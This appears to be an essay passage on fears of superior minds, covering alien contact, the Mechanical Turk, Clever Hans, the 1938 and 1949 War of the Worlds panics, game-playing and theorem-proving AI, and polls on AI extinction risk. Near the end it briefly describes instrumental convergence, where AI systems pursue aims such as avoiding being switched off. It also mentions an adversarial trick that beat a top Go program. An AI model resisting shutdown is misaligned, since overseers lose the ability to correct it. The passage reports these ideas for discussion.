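The Brookings team expected that people would most likely discover alien intelligence by listening with radio telescopes. Some astronomers also want to send messages. In 1974, Frank Drake and his colleagues used the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico to send a coded picture towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal, protested that it was dangerous to reveal our existence and location. In 2017, METI International, led by Douglas Vakoch, helped send a message to a planet of Luyten's Star, which is about 12 light years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s.

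The physicist Stephen Hawking made the best-known case against sending messages to extraterrestrials. In a 2010 television series, he said a visit from aliens might turn out much as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. Humans have had radio for little more than a century, so almost any civilisation that received a message from us would probably be much older than ours and have far better technology. We would know nothing about its aims, and we could not take back a message after sending it.

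Aliens might attack to protect themselves, without being cruel. Ferguson (2023), in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, summarises the reasoning in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008). Every civilisation wants to survive and keeps growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. No civilisation can be sure what another intends, and a weak one may suddenly develop better technology. Each therefore has a reason to destroy any other it finds. However, civilisations many light years apart may have no need to compete for the same matter, and an attack could reveal the attacker to everyone else, which weakens the argument.

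Another objection is that a few people would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone. In 2015, a group including Elon Musk and the novelist David Brin called for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent further messages. The problem becomes more serious as more groups become able to transmit. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful message to be safe, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will send it.

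Vakoch and others reply that it is too late to hide because radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades, but this is only partly true. Sofia Sheikh and colleagues calculated in 2025 that a civilisation with equipment like ours could detect our mobile phone signals from only about 4 light years away. It could detect the most powerful radar beams that astronomers have aimed at planets and asteroids from about 12,000 light years away, but these beams are brief and narrow, so most stars never receive them. Aliens who could cross interstellar space, however, would presumably have much better telescopes than ours. They might have noticed the oxygen in our atmosphere long ago and taken it as a sign of life, in which case staying silent would hide only our ability to build transmitters.

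The other main reply is that great intelligence does not imply hostility. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that aggressive civilisations would tend to destroy themselves before they became very advanced. This gives some hope, but a civilisation could be peaceful at home and ruthless abroad, as Wells's readers knew from the British Empire. A better reason for calm is that an attack across light years would take enormous resources, and uninhabited planets and asteroids could supply most raw materials without a fight.

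The debate remains unresolved. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted guidelines in 2010 under which researchers should not answer a confirmed signal without international consultation, and researchers were still working on a revision in 2025. The guidelines are voluntary, and their rule on replies does not cover a first message. As of December 2026, no treaty seems to prevent anyone with a suitable transmitter from sending one. The objection about consent therefore still stands, even if an attack is very unlikely.

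### Russell's comparison with AI

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, has used the fear of aliens to argue for taking AI more seriously. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. Russell had made the same point in a 2014 newspaper article with Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that humanity's response to AI was almost like telling the aliens to call when they got here.

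The comparison tests whether people are consistent. Most people would presumably want to start preparing as soon as they read such an email, even though it does not say that the aliens are hostile. The reason to prepare is that greater minds with unknown aims are coming, and it would apply equally if those minds came from a laboratory. Anyone who would prepare for the aliens but not for AI needs to identify a relevant difference.

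One difference between the aliens in Russell's comparison and superintelligent AI is that the aliens have announced their arrival. Iskander Rehman, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, calls superintelligent AI perhaps the closest analogue to discovering an advanced alien intelligence, and reports that many industry leaders and forecasters expect it within five to ten years. But such forecasts can be wrong in ways that a message from the aliens probably would not be. Russell's comparison shows how people should respond if superintelligence is coming, but it is not evidence that superintelligence is coming.

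People also have some control over AI, as Russell himself points out. The aliens would arrive with aims that developed without us, whereas engineers train AI systems, can test them before release and could decide not to build them. Early preparation is therefore more worthwhile for AI, because it can change the systems as well as how people receive them.

Ferguson plays down this difference when he writes that we are building the aliens to save them the journey. He cites the logic of *The Dark Forest*, but that logic depends on strangers being unable to examine one another. His more specific worry is that people will use language models to turn humans against each other, which would be dangerous even if the models had no aims of their own.

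The email also makes the arrival of superior AI sound more sudden than it is likely to be. Aliens would land on a particular date, and everyone would notice. AI systems arrive as products, and people may come to depend on them, as Butler's professor feared, long before anyone agrees that they are superior. People who wait for an event as obvious as a landing may prepare too late.

In another respect, the comparison understates the case for concern about AI. The best reasons not to worry about aliens are that they are probably very far away and have little need for anything on Earth. Neither reason applies to AI systems, which are already here and run on electricity that people also need.

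## Encounters with apparently superior minds

People have several times believed that they were facing, or would soon face, a non-human mind at least equal to their own. A chess-playing figure, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic and a supposed Martian invasion each convinced some people, but a closer look found no such mind in any of these cases. The machines that beat people at chess and Go, and that now prove famous conjectures, have passed much harder tests.

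### The chess-playing Turk

In 1770 the Hungarian official Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna a life-size figure in Turkish dress, sitting behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. Before each game he opened the cabinet's doors in turn and held a candle behind the clockwork, so that spectators thought they had seen the whole interior. Then he wound the machine up, and it beat most of the people who played it.

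A strong chess player was hiding in the cabinet. He sat on a sliding seat and moved from one side to the other as the exhibitor opened the doors in a fixed order, while dummy machinery folded into the space he had just left. Magnets in the bases of the chessmen pulled on small pieces of metal hanging under the squares, and by watching these he could tell which piece had moved. He followed the game on his own small board and worked the figure's arm with levers. He saw by candlelight, and the smoke escaped through the Turk's turban.

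A few spectators were frightened. Karl von Windisch, a friend of Kempelen's, wrote in 1783 of an old lady who hid in a window seat, as far as she could get from the evil spirit she thought possessed the machine. But most people took the Turk for a fake and only wondered how someone was controlling it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*. A history of the machine on the Edgar Allan Poe Society of Baltimore's website credits Joseph von Racknitz with the best early explanation, published in 1789. In 1834 Mouret, a French chess player who had worked inside the Turk, revealed its secret.

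Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published an essay about it in April 1836. He correctly concluded that a person controlled it, and thought he could prove this by logic alone. In a passage that ExplorePAHistory reprints, he wrote that the Turk's operations were "regulated by mind, and by nothing else".

Poe argued that a calculating machine, such as the one Charles Babbage was designing, starts from given numbers and proceeds by fixed steps to a single result. In chess, he said, no move follows necessarily from the one before, because the opponent is free to choose. *Poe Exposes Maelzel’s Automated Chess Player, Part II* (Ellison, 2017) quotes his view that the calculating machine and the chess player had nothing in common, and that a purely mechanical chess player would be by far the most wonderful invention of mankind. Poe also thought that anyone who could make a machine play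 chess could extend the method until it won every game. Because Maelzel’s chess player, the Turk, sometimes lost, he concluded that it could not be a machine.

Both arguments are wrong. A machine does not need to know its opponent's next move if it has a rule for answering each possible move. In 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that played a king and rook against a human's lone king, and it won every time. Machines can also play badly. Chess has too many possible games for a computer to work through, so programs have to estimate which positions are good, and early programs lost to ordinary players.

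Poe's observations were much better than his logic. Johann Maelzel, who owned the Turk by then, travelled with an assistant named William Schlumberger, who had no obvious duties. *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*, a contemporary summary of the essay in the New-York Spectator, picked out Poe's point that Schlumberger was always missing during games, and that his illness in Richmond had affected the exhibition. Schlumberger was the operator, but Poe wrongly placed him inside the figure, looking out through gauze on its chest.

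According to Library of America (2018), Babbage lost both of his games against the Turk and was sure it was a hoax, but he began to wonder whether a real chess-playing machine was possible. In his 1864 autobiography, he still believed that game-playing machines were bound to come.

### Clever Hans

In the summer of 1904, people came to a courtyard in Berlin to watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had been training him for about four years. Hans tapped out answers with a forefoot. He could apparently add fractions, spell words from a table of letters, tell the time, and name the date of any day in the year. He also seemed to have perfect pitch, which few people have. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14. Fraud looked unlikely because von Osten charged no admission and Hans answered strangers even when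 his owner was away.

Some zoologists welcomed Hans as evidence for Darwin's view that human and animal minds are essentially alike. The Berlin psychologist Carl Stumpf was willing to believe that a horse could think if nothing else explained the facts. He wrote that he had too much faith in human nature to fear that nothing uniquely human would remain if animals could handle numbers. The fear he dismissed was about humanity losing its special status, not about animals taking human jobs.

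Hans tended to fail when questioners did not know the answer. His admirers said he could sense their ignorance, lost respect for them and amused himself at their expense. They thus treated the most damaging evidence against his intelligence as further proof of it. In September, Stumpf and twelve other men, including a circus manager, reported that they had found no deliberate tricks. Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, though the group had not said so.

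Stumpf's colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the decisive tests in October and November 1904 and described them in *Clever Hans* (1907, English translation 1911). He alternated trials where the questioner knew the answer with trials where the questioner did not, so nobody could blame a failure on the horse's mood. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total.

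| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans was therefore getting the answers from people, and Pfungst used blinders to find out how. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. Earlier tests with smaller blinders had misled several observers because Hans sometimes managed to peer round the edge at the questioner.

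Pfungst then found the cue by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans took this as the signal to start tapping. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and his head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped about a third of a second later. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until 20, Hans tapped 20. If he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans began tapping anyway.

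Pfungst also took the horse's place in a laboratory experiment. He asked 25 people who did not know its purpose to think of a number while he tapped with his hand and watched their heads. All but two made the same involuntary movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any of them noticed it. The witnesses who honestly swore that they had given Hans no sign could not have known whether they had.

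Hans could not count or read, but he was better than the people around him at seeing movements, including some that a circus manager had looked for and missed. Augustine had credited demons with a similar skill at reading thoughts from the body. Von Osten went on exhibiting the horse, and visitors who knew exactly what to look for still insisted that there were no movements to see.

### Martians on the radio

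On 30 October 1938, the American network CBS broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, much of which imitated news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. The next day's newspapers described a national panic. The media historian W. Joseph Campbell quotes headlines such as "Radio Fake Scares Nation".

The standard estimates of the panic over the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds* come from Hadley Cantril's *The Invasion from Mars* (1940). Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, concluded that the broadcast had frightened at least a million people, and that several thousand ran into the street, drove away or called the police. The estimate of a million came from an opinion poll about six weeks later. The poll suggested that 6 million people had heard the programme, 28% of them had taken it for news, and 70% of those, or about 1.2 million, had been frightened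 or disturbed.

Readers soon confused being disturbed with panicking. *Radio*, Time's review of the book, gave the impression that 1.2 million people had run for the exits, looked down the road for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly. The poll also relied on people's memories after weeks of publicity about a panic.

Cantril's team also interviewed 135 people, most of them chosen because the broadcast had upset them. A. Brad Schwartz, whose book on the episode was reviewed in The Daily Beast, objects that Cantril deliberately sought out frightened listeners and ignored survey data from people who had known the broadcast was fiction. Interviewing frightened people is a sensible way to learn why they believed the broadcast, but it cannot show how common they were. The interviews did produce a useful finding. According to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Professor Hadley Cantril Studied Hysteria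 After 'War of the Worlds'*, listeners who switched to another station were more likely to work out the truth than those who phoned friends or asked neighbours, who might have been listening to the same programme.

Later scholars think the panic was much smaller than first reported. In Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth*, Campbell says he read dozens of news reports from the following day and found mostly anecdotes, with no good case that even tens of thousands of people had panicked. Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars*, reconstruct a bitter dispute between Cantril and his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld over who deserved credit for the study. In a popular article that the journalism institute Poynter summarises, they go further than Campbell, saying that almost nobody was fooled. They argue that newspapers exaggerated the story because radio was a threatening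 new competitor. Schwartz doubts this motive because newspaper circulation was rising along with radio's popularity.

Pooley and Socolow's "almost nobody" is probably an overstatement. They cite Frank Stanton of CBS, who recalled that most people never heard the programme and that those who did took it as a prank. But CBS had as much reason to minimise the panic as newspapers had to exaggerate it, and frightened listeners did write letters and telephone the police. The evidence best fits a small audience in which a minority felt alarmed and very few fled. Some of the frightened listeners had tuned in late and, a month after the Munich crisis, thought the attackers were Germans rather than Martians.

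In Ecuador, a similar broadcast led to deaths. On 12 February 1949, Radio Quito ran its own version with local place names, in which Martians landed north of the capital and killed a well-known announcer. People rushed into the streets. The station then admitted that the story was fiction, and according to Time, the crowd attacked at that point. *Ecuador Mob Kills 6 After Radio Fright* (1949), an Associated Press report printed in the Herald-Journal, describes people throwing petrol and burning balls of paper at the building, which the station shared with the newspaper *El Comercio*. The army used tanks and tear gas to restore order, and prosecutors drew up indictments against two of the station's staff.

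Time reported 15 deaths after the 1949 *War of the Worlds* broadcast in Quito, and the Associated Press reported at least 6. Later accounts are closer to the lower number. Wyss (2021), in *‘War of the Worlds’ 1949 radio play remake had deadly results*, says at least six, and Radiolab's *Could It Happen Again? (And Again?)* says at least seven. Wyss adds that the security forces, who had also believed the broadcast, either could not or would not help the broadcasters. The fear in Quito was real and apparently much more widespread than in New Jersey. But the deaths resulted from anger at a human deception, after listeners had stopped believing in the Martians.

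### Kasparov and Lee Sedol

In May 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in New York. Kasparov had won their previous match in 1996. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, but Kasparov thought one quiet move in the second game was too subtle for a computer, and he hinted that a human grandmaster had intervened. He was in effect accusing IBM of repeating the deception of the Turk, a supposed chess machine with a human player hidden inside. IBM turned down a rematch and retired Deep Blue, which did not ease the suspicion.

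Kasparov may also have credited the computer with more intelligence than it had. Near the end of the first game, the computer made a pointless rook move, which he reportedly took as a sign that it was calculating very far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of the computer's designers, later said that a bug had made it choose a move at random.

Other programs soon showed that computers could beat the best players without secret help from a grandmaster. In 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a personal computer, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by 4 points to 2, and before long programs on mobile phones were playing at grandmaster strength. Human help could explain one surprising game, but not thousands of games played at a level no grandmaster could reach.

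Computers took longer to beat the best Go players because the game has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, played Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, in Seoul and won four games out of five. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and partly by playing against itself. In the second game it made a move that it estimated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Commentators suspected a mistake, but the move proved excellent. Lee won the fourth game with a move to which AlphaGo had given similarly low odds. The following year a stronger version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

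Lee, who had spent his life trying to be the best, retired in 2019. He told a South Korean news agency that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity, AI, that nobody could defeat.

Most chess players carried on after computers surpassed them. The world champion is still a human, since computers do not compete for the title, and professionals now prepare their openings with programs that would beat them easily. The game has become more popular, and by the end of 2022 Chess.com had 100 million members. For a while, people working with computers could beat computers playing alone. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary machines won an online tournament in which grandmasters were also using computers. The programs then improved so much that a human partner seldom had anything to add. Cheating has become a serious problem, because a player needs only a few hints from a phone.

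Go professionals seem to have learned from the machines. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed millions of moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory, as did the number of previously untried moves.

Programs beat people in ordinary play, but not always when the opponent is looking for weaknesses. Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* leaves out this exception when it describes matches between people and programs as pointless because the programs win every time. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15. He slowly surrounded a group of stones while distracting the program elsewhere, a trick that researchers had discovered using another program. A good human player would have noticed it. A system can evidently surpass every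 human at Go and still have weaknesses that no human expert has.

### Mathematics in 2026

Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, told Live Science that AI would soon work through thousands of conjectures and might solve a few famous ones. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

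On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, and that AI had helped solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September.

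These results pass the test that Hans failed, because nobody had a proof to convey to Claude through unconscious signals. The proof can also be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. Unlike the Turk, Claude did not get all of its skill from a human expert. Alpöge did contribute a good deal. In the announcement that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

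Mathematicians' reactions were mixed. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, another Fields medallist, was excited but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, and pointed out that no human fully understood it yet. Alpöge wrote of losing a guiding light, though he thought something greater was beginning.

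A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can surpass mathematicians at mathematics, but not that it can surpass people in general. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* suggests that this ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, and that models could settle the hardest conjectures but struggle to plan a wedding.

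Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value them mainly for the understanding people gain by working on them. A solution used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which others would discuss and simplify for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a flood of statements marked true or false, without this process of discussion and simplification, "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

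They also fear for their students. Supervisors often choose a problem for the skills a student will develop by working on it, and years of such training teach people to ask new questions as well as answer old ones. If machines produce the answers, the training may lose its purpose. The declaration criticizes companies for announcing results too hastily to credit earlier work properly. It also warns that ideas from AI will never become "fully alive" unless mathematicians take them up and pass them on, and that the chain of people who do this could break.

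The medallists therefore fear the loss of a role in producing and passing on knowledge, rather than the loss of human rule or human life. They do not mention unemployment, though it is unclear who would pay for the training if nobody needed the graduates. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared AI's proofs to being dropped on the summit of Everest by air instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

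Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics was in crisis but did not sign the declaration. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objects that the declaration treats it as a mistake to want understanding chiefly in order to solve problems, as he and many other mathematicians do. His group in Cambridge had been studying how humans find proofs so that computers could do the same, but language models had already learned to prove interesting theorems without its help.

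*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested, and that nobody regrets losing the skill of finding longitude now that satellites do it. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most, but notes that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He thinks it strange to blame machines for excelling at what the profession chose to reward. He also questions the assumption that AI will become excellent at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics.

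Doğan's last point is the most serious problem for the declaration. If AI learns to explain its proofs and ask good questions, ideas will be able to survive without human mathematicians, and the case for human understanding will have to rest on its value to the people who have it. Chess players are in a stronger position than mathematicians because audiences want to watch humans play, whereas an engineer who needs a theorem does not usually care who proved it.

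Other mathematicians feared a much larger loss. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the possible risk AI poses to humanity's existence. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) says people often respond to such warnings by asking whether they have heard it all before, or whether AI companies are just generating hype. He replies that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is developing. They are unusually well placed to judge that speed because they can check the results in their own field, but a correct proof is little evidence of whether the system that found it would ever harm anyone.

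## Counts of stories and news, and surveys of opinion

The letter to the Royal Society had 42 signatures, and most earlier writers on superior minds spoke only for themselves. To find out how common a fear is, researchers have counted stories, newspaper articles and poll answers. Nearly all polls about AI and human extinction date from the last ten years or so.

### Stories about intelligent machines

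In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. The hope of living much longer (immortality) goes with the fear of losing one's identity (inhumanity), and the hope of a life free of work (ease) with the fear of becoming redundant (obsolescence). People hope AI will fulfil their desires (gratification) but fear they will then stop needing each other (alienation). They also hope AI will give them power over others (dominance) but fear it will turn against them (uprising). In each pair, the outcome depends on whether people stay in control.

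Obsolescence is a fear of losing work, and uprising is a fear of losing power or life. Inhumanity and alienation are less like displacement, because the machines may do exactly what people want and still leave them worse off. In these works, all four are fears of the consequences of a cleverer machine, not simply of being outthought.

Cave and Dihal chose the works themselves, and nobody has a complete list of stories about machines from which to draw a random sample. Their survey therefore shows which hopes and fears recur, but not how common each one is or whether readers shared it. Later, for *Scary Robots* (2019), they and Kate Coughlan turned the four pairs of hopes and fears into eight claims and put them to a representative sample of the British public. Only two claims, that AI would make life easier and that it would lengthen it, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of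 respondents thought AI meant robots, so some may have been reacting to films rather than software.

### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz collected passages about AI from thirty years of the *New York Times* and paid people online to label the hopes and worries in them. Coverage of AI increased sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. But worries about ethics, jobs and losing control of AI became more common in the later years, as did hopes for AI in medicine and education. By the end, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was more than three times what it had been in the 1980s.

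These findings are compatible, because a hopeful article can mention a worry, and a share that triples from a low level may still be low. The increase does not necessarily mean that readers had become more afraid, because reporters write about what prominent people say, and by 2014 Stephen Hawking and others were warning in newspapers about AI.

Starting the count in the 1980s also makes the fear look newer than it is. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes newspapers from the first years of electronic computing. One imagined humans dying out as "victims of their own brain products", and another called an early British computer almost as frightening as the atom bomb.

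### AI beside other threats

Polls are most useful for comparing fears when the same people answer questions about several of them. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults about nine possible causes of the end of the human race. For each cause, respondents said how likely it was and, unless they thought it impossible, how concerned they were.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
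|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth for concern, with pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) also above it. More people expected an act of God to end humanity than expected AI to, but fewer were concerned about an act of God. This may be because many believers expect God to save something of value, which is what distinguishes an apocalypse from extinction for Moynihan. Some people evidently believe that a greater mind may end humanity but are not worried about it.

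YouGov also asks people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. In August 2025, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of 1,128 Americans picked nuclear war, 16% robots or AI, 12% a religious apocalypse, 3% zombies and 2% an alien invasion. Republicans were about as likely to pick a religious apocalypse (19%) as AI (18%), while Democrats were more likely to pick AI (12%) than a religious apocalypse (5%).

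In Britain, the share of people picking AI as a danger to humanity rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a public warning from leading figures in the field. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that Britons had not become more likely to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. Two percent picked alien invasion in both YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people* in 2016 and the YouGov (2022) poll.

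The share of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race fell and then rose again. It was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November in the YouGov (2023) poll, and 36% in late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adults between 31 March and 2 April, put it at 45%, about the same as three years earlier, although AI had improved enormously. That poll was taken before AI proved a series of famous conjectures in the autumn, so it cannot show whether the proofs changed anyone's mind.

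### How the wording changes the answer

The share of people who seem to fear AI depends heavily on the question. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) has one of the lowest figures. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI if asked to list the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without being given any suggestions. At the other extreme, 75% of Britons told YouGov in December 2025 that they were concerned AI could pose a threat to humanity, a phrase that need not mean extinction.

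| What the pollster asked about | Country and date | Share naming AI or agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Three likely causes of extinction, with no list | Britain, 2024 | 9% |
| Up to three likely causes, from a list | United States, August 2025 | 16% |
| Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | United States, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Concern that AI will end the human race | United States, March–April 2026 | 45% |
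| Concern that AI could pose a threat to humanity | Britain, December 2025 | 75% |

The countries and dates differ too, but those differences can hardly explain a gap this wide. A comment under the forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* describes one problem with asking how "concerned" people are. Someone may answer "very concerned" because they think the outcome is likely, or only because it would be terrible if it happened.

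Naming a cause can also raise concern. In the April 2023 poll, before it mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. These answers are inconsistent, because nuclear weapons are only one of the ways the human race could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a more general one that includes it.

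Other changes made almost no difference. In a larger poll earlier that month, the question about AI ending the human race came after one about pausing AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" and might have made people more worried. In the new poll, YouGov asked about a pause afterwards, dropped a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, and asked about eight other dangers as well as AI. The share concerned about AI was 46% in both polls.

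The same poll found more concern among people who used AI tools often (63%) than among those who never did (37%). Using AI evidently doesn't reassure people, but it may not be the cause of their concern. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity, and they were also much more concerned about extinction in general. If young people use AI more, age could explain much of the difference between frequent users and non-users.

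### Jobs, control and political priorities

More people worry about losing work and control to AI than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 76% were at least somewhat concerned about AI replacing human jobs, and 80% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. Only 54% said that AI is already more intelligent than people or is at least somewhat likely to become so, so some people must fear for jobs without expecting AI to surpass us. Respondents seem to fear mostly for other people's jobs, since only 36% of those in work were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay.

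In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right, and 8% thought it too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had put the first share at 63% in February. In the October poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect the country's workers.

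*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which reports on the October poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota. His main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *The Terminator* and its killer robots, and said people relate to that. He did not think he could do anything to control AI.

Theusch's resignation may help to explain an odd result in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Most of those who thought extinction likely therefore did not treat AI as a political priority. They may feel that politicians cannot do much about extinction, or expect it to be far off. Some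 may have ticked "likely" without much thought.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers know far more about the technology than the public does, but their answers also depend on the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Different groups answered slightly different questions about the risk of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

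Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this outcome, 1,321 researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Another group, asked how likely it was that humans would be unable to control advanced AI and that this would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10%. The two medians are inconsistent in the same way as the public's answers about nuclear weapons, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since people tend to give round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. A third version limited the question to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%.

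All three questions combine two kinds of displacement, so a researcher who expects humans to survive as well-kept pets, much as Butler described, would give the same answer as one who expects them all to die. The survey is also three years old, and its respondents had not seen AI prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a similar question before hearing the speakers, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, three times that of Grace's researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

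Even experts may not have considered the arguments closely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to know least about such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may look for the arguments.

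### Spirits, aliens and the missing polls

Belief in evil spirits is still common. Verasight's *Belief in the Devil is widespread, but it varies* (2026) found that 58% of 1,000 American adults believed in the Devil at least moderately, and 26% absolutely. In a YouGov poll that the Miami Herald reported, 43% believed in demons. That is close to the share concerned that AI will end the human race, but the first figure measures belief and the second measures concern. Someone can believe in demons and feel safe from them, as Augustine hoped Christians would.

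Beliefs about spirits, magic and aliens vary widely between countries. In most of the 36 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025), at least half of adults believed that animals can have spirits or spiritual energies. Pew also found that 87% of adults in Ghana, 72% in Colombia and 56% in Mexico thought that spells, curses or other magic can influence people's lives. In a 2022 Ipsos poll cited in Scholastic's *Aliens On the Way*, 43% of adults in India thought aliens would visit Earth the following year, compared with 17% in the United States and 8% in Japan.

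Many Americans believe in advanced aliens without being very afraid of them. In YouGov's *Space and Aliens* (2026), a poll of 1,105 adults in April, 65% thought that any aliens we encountered would probably be far more technologically advanced than humans, and 48% thought aliens had definitely or probably visited Earth in recent years. But only 36% thought aliens would be hostile, and 25% expected a visit to have a negative effect on civilisation. Few people list an alien invasion among the likely causes of extinction, perhaps partly because some may believe that aliens have already visited and done no obvious harm.

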